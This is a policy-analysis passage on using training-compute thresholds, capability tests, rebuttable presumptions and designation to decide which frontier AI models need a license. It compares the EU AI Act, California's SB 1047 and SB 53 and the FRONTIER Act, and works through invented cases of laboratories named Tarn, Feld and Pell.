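A developer has to reserve its chips well ahead, so before a training run begins it knows roughly how many operations the run will take. The European Commission (2025) gives two ways of estimating the total in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*. One is to multiply the number of chips by the seconds they run, each chip's peak operations per second, and the share of that peak it reaches in practice. Suppose that Tarn, the invented laboratory, uses 25,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Each has a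 peak of about 989 trillion operations a second, and the Commission's examples assume that chips reach half their peak. The total is about 9.6 × 10^25 operations, and four more days of training would take it past 10^26.

The other method calculates the total from the model's size and training data. For a standard language model, the total is roughly 6 × P × D, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that the model trains on. A model with a trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training data needs about 9 × 10^25 operations. An inspector who has the figures for both methods can check the results against each other and against the cloud provider's bills.

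Neither method requires anyone to agree about what the model can do. Training compute has still been a useful guide to ability, because models have usually improved when developers used more of it. Operations cost money, so a high threshold leaves out universities and most startups. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, adds that the largest runs need so many scarce chips and so much energy that regulators could keep track of the few companies able to attempt them.

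The estimates are rough, however. The Commission accepts any figure that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a model reported at 9 × 10^25 could have taken 1.17 × 10^26. A licensing law with a threshold of 10^26 and the same margin should make developers notify the regulator once their estimate reaches about 7.7 × 10^25, because the true figure could then be above the threshold.

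### How the main thresholds differ

*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, compares the wording of President Biden's 2023 executive order, the EU's AI Act and California's SB 1047. The FRONTIER Act closely follows the definitions in SB 53, which are available in the legal database Counsel Stack.

| Law or bill | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
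| 2023 executive order | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for a model trained mainly on biological sequence data | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 floating-point operations in total | In force |
| SB 1047, final version | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations costing over $10 million | Vetoed in September 2024 |
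| SB 53 | More than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications" | In force |
| FRONTIER Act | The same number, including later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other substantial modification" | Bill |

The executive order also contained a broad definition based on dangerous abilities, but the compute threshold alone decided who had to report until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions. The EU's threshold is ten times lower, and crossing it only creates a presumption, which the developer can contest.

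SB 1047 changed more than the others. The version that the California Senate passed in May 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and any model that could reasonably be expected to match the performance of a model trained with that much compute in 2024. After critics complained that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators replaced the performance test with the cost condition. The earlier version would have covered more models as training methods became more efficient, while the final version would have covered fewer as computing became cheaper, because a model had to exceed both the compute and cost thresholds.

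On the Commission's assumptions, 10^26 operations take about 56 million hours on an H100. If the chip rents for $2 an hour, the run costs $112 million, which is above SB 1047's $100 million threshold, so the bill covers the model. At $1.75 an hour, the run costs $98 million and the bill doesn't cover the same model. A June 2024 draft in the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would also have raised the dollar threshold every year with inflation, so falling rental prices and a rising threshold would both have widened the gap.

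*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends separate thresholds for compute and cost, with either one enough to trigger regulation. A developer can reduce its compute by paying people to write training data, or reduce its cost by having a model generate the data. If a drafter includes a cost threshold, joining it to the compute threshold with "or" is safer, since both measure the effort that went into one model.

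The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has a small drafting problem. It defines "substantial modification" as a significant change in how a frontier model is deployed, such as publishing the weights, which takes no training compute. A drafter who copies the clause should replace the term with "any further training".

### What goes into the total

Two honest developers can count the compute used for the same project and get totals on different sides of a threshold. The American texts specify only that later training counts. The Commission's guidelines are much more detailed, and Casper and colleagues propose stricter rules, mainly to stop developers from moving work into categories that do not count.

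| Compute spent on | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Failed experiments and discarded versions | Leave out if only the staff learned from them | Count |
| Synthetic data | Count unless the data are public | Count, except free data from others |
| Training a teacher model | Leave out | Count, except a free open model from others |
| Reinforcement learning | Count | Count |
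| Weights merged from other models | Count | Count, except free open weights from others |
| Safety testing | Leave out | Leave out if it does nothing for the model's abilities |
| Fine-tuning by another firm | Separate test: more than a third of the original compute | No recommendation |

Under the Commission's general rule, a developer counts all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. An abandoned run usually contributes only lessons for the staff, so the developer does not count it. If the developer restarts from a checkpoint saved before the run went wrong, the compute used up to that checkpoint should count, because the final model builds on that training.

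It is harder to decide whether to count discarded versions of a model. Developers often train several versions and keep the best. Casper and colleagues would count the compute for all of them, while the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends leaving out discarded branches. The Commission's treatment of synthetic data (training data generated by a model) supports counting them all. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed them to choose the 10. The same reasoning applies to a developer that trains five versions of a model and keeps one.

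The Commission's total excludes the compute used to generate public synthetic data, because nobody can reliably tell such data apart from other public data. A developer could therefore use 2 × 10^25 operations to generate data, publish the data, and then train on them without counting those operations. Casper and colleagues suggest closing this loophole by counting the compute behind anything the developer released openly in, for example, the six months before the project began. This would also cover a developer that published a half-finished model and then built on it without counting the earlier compute.

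Distillation, in which a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", can reduce the total much further. Under the Commission's rules, the developer counts the compute used to generate the student's private training data but not the compute used to train the teacher. A teacher that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train could therefore have a student with much of the same ability and a total of 2 × 10^25. The developer would already have needed permission for the teacher under a license for training, but under a license for release it could keep the teacher for internal use and sell the student without permission.

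Casper and colleagues cite the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. Its developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million, which left out the cost of R1, the model used as its teacher. But DeepSeek built the published version of R1 on V3's base, so adding all of R1's compute would count some operations twice. A law that counts the compute used to train teacher models, or merged weights that share an ancestor, should require the developer to count each operation once.

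New York tried another approach. The RAISE Act covers models distilled from a covered model as well as those above 10^26 operations and $100 million, according to Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn's *Beyond FLOPs*, though the paper cites the 2025 bill text, which the state later amended. This avoids adding up the teacher's compute. But people now post huge amounts of chatbot output online, and almost any new language model learns from some of it. A distillation clause therefore needs to cover only deliberate training on a teacher's outputs and set a minimum size, so that a graduate student's project does not need a license.

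All three current texts would count reinforcement learning, but it is uncertain how much of it. Producing the model's attempts at each task can take more operations than adjusting the weights. The attempts are privately generated training data, so the Commission's rule for synthetic data would probably include them, even the ones that teach the model nothing. The Commission's guidelines exclude the compute used to train a separate model that scores the attempts. A licensing law should explicitly count the attempts, or developers that rely heavily on reinforcement learning will report totals that are far too low.

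When one firm fine-tunes another's model, the drafter has to choose between a threshold set as a share of the original model's training compute and a fixed one. A firm that spends 5 × 10^25 operations modifying a model that took 10^27 has used 5 percent of the original compute. That is well below the European Commission's one-third and the 25 percent in SB 1047's June draft, but above the fixed 3 × 10^25 in SB 1047's final version. The Commission prefers a relative threshold because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it does not want to discourage work on smaller ones. A fixed threshold suits a license better because a larger model is usually more dangerous to alter, although a relative one is fair between firms.

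SB 53 appears to exclude such a firm unless it has itself used, or intends to use, the full threshold amount of compute. If the firm does not know how much compute the original took, the Commission lets it use a third of the relevant EU threshold as its cutoff instead. American drafters could copy this fallback, since closed developers rarely publish their compute totals.

The regulator needs to be able to check a developer's compute count, whatever the counting rules are. Casper and colleagues want an itemized report with a reason for every estimate and exemption, as in financial accounting. They also treat companies in a formal partnership as one developer, so that two firms cannot avoid the threshold by each training half of a model. The Commission tells developers to count every operation equally, so switching to less precise arithmetic, which chips perform faster, does not lower the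 total.

### A model that crosses the line late

Suppose Tarn spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pretraining and 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning. The total, 9 × 10^25, is under 10^26, and Tarn releases the model. Six months later it retrains the model with another 1.5 × 10^25 operations, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. None of the laws in the table required a license, but a drafter might use any of their tests in a licensing law.

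| Test | When Tarn would need a license |
|---|---|
| 2023 executive order | Unclear, because the definition does not mention later training |
| EU AI Act | Before pretraining |
| SB 1047, final version | Probably never |
| SB 53 | Before the update, or before pretraining if Tarn already planned the update |
| FRONTIER Act | When the update begins, or two-thirds of the way through it |

Under the EU's test, Tarn's planned total is already nine times the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate their compute before a large pretraining run and to notify it within two weeks of learning that they will cross the threshold. It treats any later work Tarn does on the model as part of the same model, so the update would not create a new one.

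SB 1047 fails to cover Tarn's updated model because it tests original training and fine-tuning separately. The fine-tuning test applies only to a model made from one the bill already covers, and Tarn's first version was too small to be covered. The update is also only half the size the test requires. A court might add the update to the original training, but the bill would still not cover the model if the whole project had cost less than $100 million.

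The two newer American texts differ on when they begin to cover a developer. SB 53 covers one that "intends to use" enough compute. The FRONTIER Act covers one that has trained a frontier model or "initiated the training" of one, and it defines a frontier model by the compute already spent on it. On a strict reading, no frontier model exists until the total passes 10^26, which happens 10^25 operations into the update. A regulator can hardly require permission for training that began weeks earlier. A licensing law should use SB 53's phrase and require developers to apply before starting any training that would take the total over the threshold.

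The regulator would still be reviewing a model that customers have used for six months. Refusing permission would stop the update but leave the earlier version on the market, and the two might be almost equally capable. The notice duty at 7.7 × 10^25 would help, because Tarn would have had to contact the regulator before its first release.

A running total also never goes down, so a developer that retrains a model every month will eventually cross any threshold, even if the updates only keep the model's knowledge current. After granting the first license, the regulator should stop counting operations and look only at what each update changes.

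### Where current models stand

Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, released in July 2024. Epoch AI, a research group that estimates training compute from public evidence, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, at about 2 × 10^25 and xAI's Grok 4, from 2025, at about 5 × 10^26. By June 2025, Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10^25. The EU's threshold of 10^25 therefore covers models on the scale of the best in 2023, while a threshold of 10^26 covered far fewer models.

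There seem to be no public estimates of the training compute of 2026's closed models, such as Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6, so outsiders can't tell how far above 10^26 operations these models are, or whether some fall below it. Before setting a new threshold, a legislature should require developers to report their totals in confidence, so that it doesn't have to guess.

Older cases show that a compute threshold can miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. That is a third of the EU's threshold, yet DeepSeek reported scores close to those of the leading closed models of late 2024. In September 2025 Epoch argued that GPT-5 had probably taken less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. If so, a threshold between the two would have covered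 GPT-4.5 but not GPT-5, the stronger model.

### The case against the threshold, and the defense

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and regulators overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

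Early in 2025, Caputo objected more specifically that most frontier rules assumed developers would keep improving models by scaling up pretraining. He cited reports that the returns were shrinking and that companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. He doubted that the EU's threshold would capture this shift unless regulators stretched the phrase about cumulative compute "quite far". A few months later the Commission did roughly that by counting the compute used for synthetic data and fine-tuning. This answers much of his objection about training, but it still leaves out the compute a model uses while answering.

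In *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at Cravath, argue that any compute threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. They point to designs that get similar results with less compute, such as Griffin, a Google DeepMind model that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. They also warn that developers might stop training just short of the threshold and release worse models, or choose research directions to avoid regulation. A license would strengthen that temptation, because developers would face possible delay or refusal as well as paperwork. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn still want a clear line, because they think a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty, but they do not name a better number.

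In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defend thresholds while accepting that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They consider compute the best available initial filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. They think a regulator should not use it alone to decide what safeguards a model needs. Much of the criticism does not apply to this position. A filter can flag some harmless models, because the examination that follows will identify them.

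The defense is weaker when a dangerous model falls below the threshold, because the model then goes unexamined. It is also weaker for licensing than for the notification duties that Heim and Koessler had in mind. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold would only have to file a form under a notification rule, but might wait months for a license. A licensing law can reduce both errors by using compute only to decide who must apply, granting permission quickly when tests show little danger, and giving the regulator some authority over models below the threshold.

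### Signs of a badly set threshold

A regulator should look for these signs:

- Testers keep finding dangerous abilities in models below the threshold, which suggests that it is too high.
- Nearly every model that the regulator reviews turns out to be harmless, which suggests that it is too low.
- Developers report many totals just under the threshold.
- Spending on teacher models, public synthetic data or other uncounted work grows much faster than spending on counted training.
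- Independent accountants put the same model on different sides of the threshold.
- Most models cross it through updates after release.

If dangerous models keep appearing below the threshold while most of those above it are harmless, moving the threshold will not help, because compute no longer separates the two groups. If many models fall just below the threshold, developers are designing around it or underreporting their compute. The regulator can see this only if developers who do not need a license also report their compute, so the duty to notify should start some way below the threshold, perhaps at half of it.

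## Capability tests, presumptions and designation

A legislature can accept that any compute threshold will misclassify some models, or it can let developers argue that a harmless model above the threshold should be exempt and let the regulator extend the rules to a dangerous model below it.

A fixed rule covers any model trained with more than a stated number of operations, whatever the model can do, and accepts that some models will be misclassified. California's SB 53 works this way. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that the legislature suggests addressing this risk through further legislation.

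A rebuttable presumption covers every model above the threshold, but a developer can exempt its model by proving that it should not be covered. Under designation, the regulator decides case by case which firms or models the law covers. The three tools differ in who bears the burden when nobody yet knows whether a model is dangerous.

| Legal tool | Who must produce evidence of danger or safety | What happens while the evidence is unclear |
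|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Nobody | The law covers everything above the line and nothing below it |
| Rebuttable presumption | The developer | The law keeps applying to the model |
| Designation | The regulator | The law does not yet apply to the model |

A law can presume that models above a compute threshold are covered and let regulators designate smaller ones, as the EU's AI Act does. The developer of a large model then has to rebut the presumption, while the public bears the risk from a smaller model until regulators designate it. American state laws have mostly copied only the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares six state bills with European and voluntary rules, lists the direct designation of smaller models among the features that set the EU apart.

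### Writing a capability threshold

A law could also name the dangerous ability directly instead of using a proxy. President Biden's 2023 executive order did this in its broad definition, which covered models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security". Its examples were making it substantially easier for non-experts to make biological or similar weapons, enabling powerful cyberattacks through automated discovery of software flaws, and evading human control by deception. The definition also covered models that someone could easily modify to do these things, and models with safeguards meant to prevent such uses.

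Words like "substantially" and "easily" are too loose for a license, because two honest testers could disagree about what they mean. A usable capability threshold has to specify what the model does, for what kind of user, and compared with what other help that person could get. It also has to specify the test conditions, such as whether the safeguards are on, which tools the model has and how long the testers may try.

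Even then, luck affects the result. Suppose a law covers any model that breaks into at least 3 of 20 test systems. A model that succeeds 10 percent of the time on average would reach 3 in about a third of test sessions, and one that succeeds 20 percent of the time would fall short in about a fifth. Testing on more systems would reduce both errors but take longer.

A worse problem is that nobody can measure a model's capabilities before it is trained, so a capability threshold can determine who needs a license to release a model but not who needs one to train it. A legislature could cover any model "reasonably expected" to have the capability. But the developer would then make the forecast that decides whether it needs a license, and it knows more about the project than the regulator does.

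The threshold can also be relative. The EU asks whether a model matches the most advanced models, so the level rises as those models improve. This suits a law aimed at risks that nobody has identified yet, since those are most likely to appear in the strongest models. It works less well for a law aimed at known dangers, because a model that can help someone make a weapon does not become safer when a better model appears.

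*Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes another option, covering models that regulators do not yet understand. Similarly, under American chemicals law, the Environmental Protection Agency lists the chemicals that companies have already made in the country, and a manufacturer needs clearance for any other. Models would leave the licensing regime once regulators knew them well enough. This test is close to the reason for licensing frontier models, but someone would still have to decide when a model had become familiar, and the regulator would probably need compute thresholds or designation to do it.

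### How the EU Act classifies a model

The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that only forecasts the weather or plays chess does not count, even if training it took ten times that many operations.

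Article 51 of the EU AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has high-impact capabilities.

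The procedure in the European Commission's *Article 52* begins when the developer notifies the Commission, which it has two weeks to do. Under the guidelines, the developer should give its compute estimate to two significant figures and explain how it made the estimate.

With that notification, the developer may argue that its model, "exceptionally", does not pose systemic risks, but it carries the burden of proof. It should submit actual or forecast benchmark results and is strongly advised to add any other information relevant to the model's abilities, such as its size, its training data and the tools it will use. Developers often have to notify before training starts, so these arguments may concern a model that does not exist yet.

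A developer's arguments succeed only if they "manifestly" call the presumption into question. The Commission looks at how far the model exceeds the threshold and how it compares with the most advanced models at that time. It does not count safeguards, because in its view a model with good safeguards still poses risks that its developer must keep managing. A licensing law should copy this rule. Safeguards are a reason to grant a license, but a developer that could cite them to avoid applying would be deciding for itself whether they were adequate.

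Before the Commission rejects the arguments, it must send the developer a draft decision, let it respond and give it access to the file. It must also give reasons. Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision.

The Commission can also designate a model, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a body of independent experts that advises on enforcement. Annex XIII of the Act lists seven criteria. The first three, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII*, are the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and the training compute. The other four are the types of input and output, results on benchmarks and other evaluations (including how autonomously the model can act), reach among businesses, and the number of registered end users. Under the annex, a model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once it is available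 to 10,000 registered business users there.

A model can qualify as posing systemic risk because of its users as well as its abilities. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model may pose systemic risk because it is very capable or because it significantly affects the market for other reasons.

| What happens | Effect on the developer's duties |
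|---|---|
| The developer offers no rebuttal | They start when the model crosses the threshold |
| The Commission rejects a rebuttal | They start on the same date, because filing arguments suspends nothing |
| The Commission accepts a rebuttal | They end when the developer hears of the decision, but it must notify again if the facts change substantially |
| The Commission designates a model for its capabilities or impact | They start when the developer hears of the decision |
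| The Commission designates a model whose developer failed to notify | They start from the date the model crossed the threshold, and the Commission may fine the developer |

A developer whose model the Commission has designated for its capabilities or impact can ask for a reassessment after six months. The developer must give "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again.

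Much of this detail comes from non-binding guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and the court might accept a rebuttal that the Commission would refuse.

### Duties without permission

A developer in the systemic-risk class takes on duties but never needs to wait for approval, so none of these steps is a license. It must evaluate its model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to test models itself, order changes or a recall, and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

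Drafters who attach a license to the same system have to reconsider the consequences of mistakes, because a developer whose harmless model was presumed to need a license could not begin work while it contested the presumption. The law would need a deadline for ruling on rebuttals, and it could let the developer start training under basic security conditions in the meantime, but not release the model.

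### Has anyone used these powers?

No rebuttal or designation under the AI Act seems to have become public by early December 2026. The Commission has had the power to make these decisions since August 2025, but much of the supporting structure is newer. The Commission appointed a 60-member scientific panel whose work includes model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The panel held its second regular meeting, and its first in person, on November 23, 2026 (European Commission, *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*).

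The Commission has so far used its other powers. On August 29 it sent its first formal requests for information, some of them about safety, security and outside evaluation (Mondaq, *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*). Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. These inquiries concern how developers behave and do not show how the Commission would decide a close case about coverage.

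Outsiders might never hear of a successful rebuttal. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually appear there, but a model whose rebuttal was accepted would not be listed.

The Digital Markets Act, an older EU law, offers some evidence of how the Commission might treat rebuttals under Article 52. It presumes that online platforms above certain sizes are "gatekeepers", and its rebuttal clause uses nearly the same words. In September 2023 the Commission accepted that Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser were not gateways even though they met the size thresholds. In February 2024 it decided not to designate Apple's iMessage or Microsoft's Bing, Edge and advertising service. It rejected the arguments of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. But all these companies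 were arguing about existing services with years of usage records, and an AI developer might have only forecasts.

### A scientific model above the line

Suppose a materials company called Feld plans to train a model using 1.4 × 10^25 operations, mostly on scientific papers and laboratory data. If the model only predicts the properties of new alloys, it is not general-purpose, and Feld has no presumption to rebut.

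Suppose instead that the model also answers questions and writes code. It is now probably general-purpose, and its training compute is above 10^25 FLOP. Feld notifies the Commission and argues that the model will be far behind the leaders. It submits forecasts, based on smaller versions, which suggest that the model will score on general tests what leading models scored two years earlier. It also explains that most of the compute went into simulated chemistry data. It helps Feld that the model is only slightly over the threshold, since the Commission considers the size of the excess.

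If Feld's forecasts suggest that its model will design toxic molecules better than any general model, the Commission has to decide whether leading in one dangerous field is enough to match "the most advanced models". The guidelines do not settle this. Feld could win on its model's average scores even if the model is more dangerous than several that the Act covers, or lose because of one specialist ability that the law does not mention.

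A licensing law should exempt a developer only if the developer shows that its model will lack each of a short list of dangerous abilities. A poor general score should not be enough. Any exemption based on forecasts should expire when training ends, so that Feld has to confirm it with tests of the finished model.

### A distilled model below the line

Pell, the invented 40-person company, has a model trained with 4 × 10^25 operations that gives serious help to someone planning a cyberattack. Pell keeps that model in-house and uses its outputs to train a smaller one for sale. The smaller model takes 6 × 10^24 operations, including those spent generating the training data, and is almost as good at finding software flaws. It is below the EU's threshold because the guidelines do not count the compute used to train the larger model.

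Pell has no duty to notify anyone about the small model, so the Commission first has to hear of it, perhaps through a complaint or an alert from the scientific panel. It can then request documents and test the model. Under the Annex XIII criteria, the parameters, data, compute and small number of customers all suggest an ordinary model, and only the test results suggest otherwise.

The legal standard makes the Commission's case harder still, because the Commission has to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Pell can reply that its model writes, reasons and translates much worse than the leading models, and that hardly anyone uses it. The Commission might win by relying on the cyber results, but a court could reasonably disagree. A law meant to catch this model needs to allow designation based on a specific dangerous ability, without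 requiring general excellence or many users.

Pell's in-house teacher may also fall outside the definition reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex XIII*, which leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. The guidelines do treat some internal uses as placing a model on the market, such as use in a process that is essential to a service the company sells. A licensing law that also aims to address theft and internal use should let the regulator designate a model even if no one outside the company can use it.

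Designation also comes late, when customers may already have used Pell's small model for months, and a license requirement would make its sale illegal as soon as the decision took effect. The regulator could grant an interim license with a deadline for Pell to apply, unless the danger justifies an immediate suspension. Pell should not face a penalty for sales before designation if it reported its compute honestly.

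### How MetLife escaped designation

American financial regulators have already lost a court case over a designation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators chaired by the Treasury Secretary. The Council can designate a nonbank financial company for Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress or the nature of its business could threaten the country's financial stability. Two-thirds of the voting members must agree, including the Treasury Secretary. The company can ask for a hearing and then sue.

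The Council designated the insurers AIG and Prudential and the lender GE Capital in 2013, and the insurer MetLife in December 2014. MetLife sued, and on March 30, 2016, Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington rescinded its designation.

She accepted that MetLife was the kind of company the Council could designate. Her objections were to how the Council had reached its decision:

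- Its 2012 guidance had promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. In MetLife's case the Council assumed the distress, asked only what would follow, and denied that it had changed its approach.
- The guidance defined a threat as one severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. The Council described how MetLife's failure might spread but never estimated the losses.
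- The Council refused to consider what supervision would cost MetLife, although the Supreme Court had ruled in 2015 that an agency told to act as "appropriate" must normally consider cost.

The government appealed, then dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court ruled on whether Collyer was right.

An AI regulator could lose a case against Pell on the same grounds. It might promise in its guidance to assess how likely criminals are to use the model, then skip that step when making its decision. It might cite a test score without showing how much more damage an attacker could do with the model than with tools already available. It might refuse to consider what a license would cost a 40-person company.

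Congress could prevent some of this by stating exactly what the regulator has to prove. The statute could require proof that the model has a listed ability and make the likelihood of misuse irrelevant to whether the model is covered. It could also say that cost matters when the regulator sets license conditions but not when it decides whether the developer needs a license. In its guidance, the regulator should promise only the analysis it intends to do each time. Thinner guidance would not be a safe alternative, since courts require an agency to explain its decisions anyway.

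Statutory wording has mattered more since 2024, when the Supreme Court stopped requiring courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. A judge would now decide independently what a phrase such as "equivalent capabilities" means. *Legal Considerations* notes that the change matters much less where Congress has expressly told an agency to define a term.

MetLife waited 15 months for its ruling. A developer might have withdrawn or replaced its model by then, which would make a victory nearly worthless. A licensing law should send these appeals to a named court and require a ruling within a few weeks.

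### Predictability, evasion and arbitrary use

A fixed rule is the most predictable option for developers. Annex XIII is the kind of multi-part test that Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn distrust. It could be hardest on small companies, because they have the least money for finding out whether a regulator might designate them.

But a bright line also shows a developer how to stay outside the law. Pell's small model is legal in the EU without extra duties because the Commission published its counting rules, as it should have. A designation power makes relying on the line risky, because staying below it may not keep Pell outside the law. Even a rarely used power can have this effect if developers believe the regulator would use it.

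Designation also lets officials single out a company they dislike, as some observers suspected when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models under undisclosed criteria. Published criteria would help prevent that, but a regulator can also misuse designation by leaving a favored company alone. The Financial Stability Oversight Council released GE Capital from designation in 2016, after the company had sold most of its business, and released AIG in 2017 and Prudential in 2018, under a new administration. Since then it has supervised no non-bank company through this power. Its members thought the remaining risks were acceptable, while critics thought the Council had given up. Whoever was right, an outsider could not easily have forced it to act.

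A few limits would keep most of the benefit of designation:

- The regulator may designate only models above a floor, such as a tenth of the compute threshold, or models that a developer deliberately distilled from a covered one.
- A developer can ask for an advance ruling, and the regulator must answer within 30 days.
- If independent experts raise an alert, the regulator must publish its decision and reasons, withholding details that would help an attacker.
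- Each designation lapses after two years unless the regulator renews it on fresh evidence.

The floor would protect university groups and most startups, but it would miss any dangerous model trained below it. The advance ruling would help Pell most, because Pell could learn before signing contracts whether the model it was about to sell needed a license. To get a ruling, Pell would have to disclose its test results, which would give the regulator information about small models that it would not otherwise receive.

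## Keeping the coverage rules up to date

Designation lets a regulator cover one dangerous model at a time. If the compute threshold is badly out of date, the regulator would have to designate dozens of models, so a licensing law also needs a way to change the threshold. Numerical thresholds are particularly likely to become obsolete, as the Institute for Law & AI warned in *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025).

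### Two ways to go out of date

A fixed threshold covers more firms every year because developers keep using more compute. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to train the largest models had been growing four- to fivefold a year. Suppose a developer trained its best model with 10^25 operations and then increased its compute fourfold each year. It would pass a threshold of 10^26 in about 20 months and need a license, even if the leading developers had moved on to 10^27.

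Over time, developers need less compute to reach a given ability, because they find better model designs, training methods and data. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, an ability that took 10^26 operations to reach would take about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. The table shows how much these figures depend on the rate.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | After one year | After two years | After three years |
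|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5.6 × 10^25 | 3.1 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| Threefold | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| Sixfold | 1.7 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

Epoch researchers and colleagues estimated in a 2024 study that the compute language models needed to reach a given performance had halved about every eight months, a little under a threefold reduction a year. Their 95 percent confidence interval ran from five to 14 months, or from about 5.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year, so sixfold a year is slightly beyond the fast end. They measured how well models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. The compute needed for a dangerous ability, such as planning a cyberattack, could fall faster or slower, and the study came too early to capture recent gains from reinforcement learning.

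The two kinds of aging require opposite corrections. If a legislature wants to license only the leading developers, and their compute grows fourfold a year, a threshold of 10^26 operations should rise to 1.6 × 10^27 after two years. If it wants to license every model with the abilities that initially required 10^26 operations, and the compute needed falls by two-thirds each year, the threshold should fall to 1.1 × 10^25 after two years. These figures differ by a factor of 144, so the legislature has to choose between the two aims before it can tell a regulator how to update the threshold.

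American export controls on supercomputers went wrong in a similar way. In the 1990s they defined a supercomputer by how many millions of theoretical operations it could perform each second. Ordinary computers soon became that fast, and the Clinton administration had to revise the figure repeatedly to avoid hurting American manufacturers. Eventually the measure itself stopped being useful, and for several years the controls were ineffective at best, according to *Legal Considerations*. Changing the number would not have fixed that. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), from the state's expert group, accordingly recommended that policymakers be able to replace the metric as well as the value.

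### Who may change the threshold

| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act (2024 bill) | Congress, after recommendations at least every two years | Either |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | A Commerce Department official, by regulation | Up only |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Either |
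| SB 53 | The California legislature, after yearly recommendations | Either |
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | A state agency, by yearly regulation | Either |

The Senate bill, now defunct, would have left every change to Congress. Its text, in AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), is slightly misleading on this point. The definition of a covered model begins "Except as provided in subparagraph (B)", and that subparagraph is headed "Alternate definition". But it contains no definition and only requires the commerce secretary to send Congress recommended changes, based on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, nuclear, cyber and similar risks.

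The FRONTIER Act delegates the decision to a new Under Secretary, who under the U.S. House of Representatives text "may by regulation increase" the thresholds for compute, revenue and spending. The Under Secretary would have to review them at least every two years, but only to decide whether an increase is warranted. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds.

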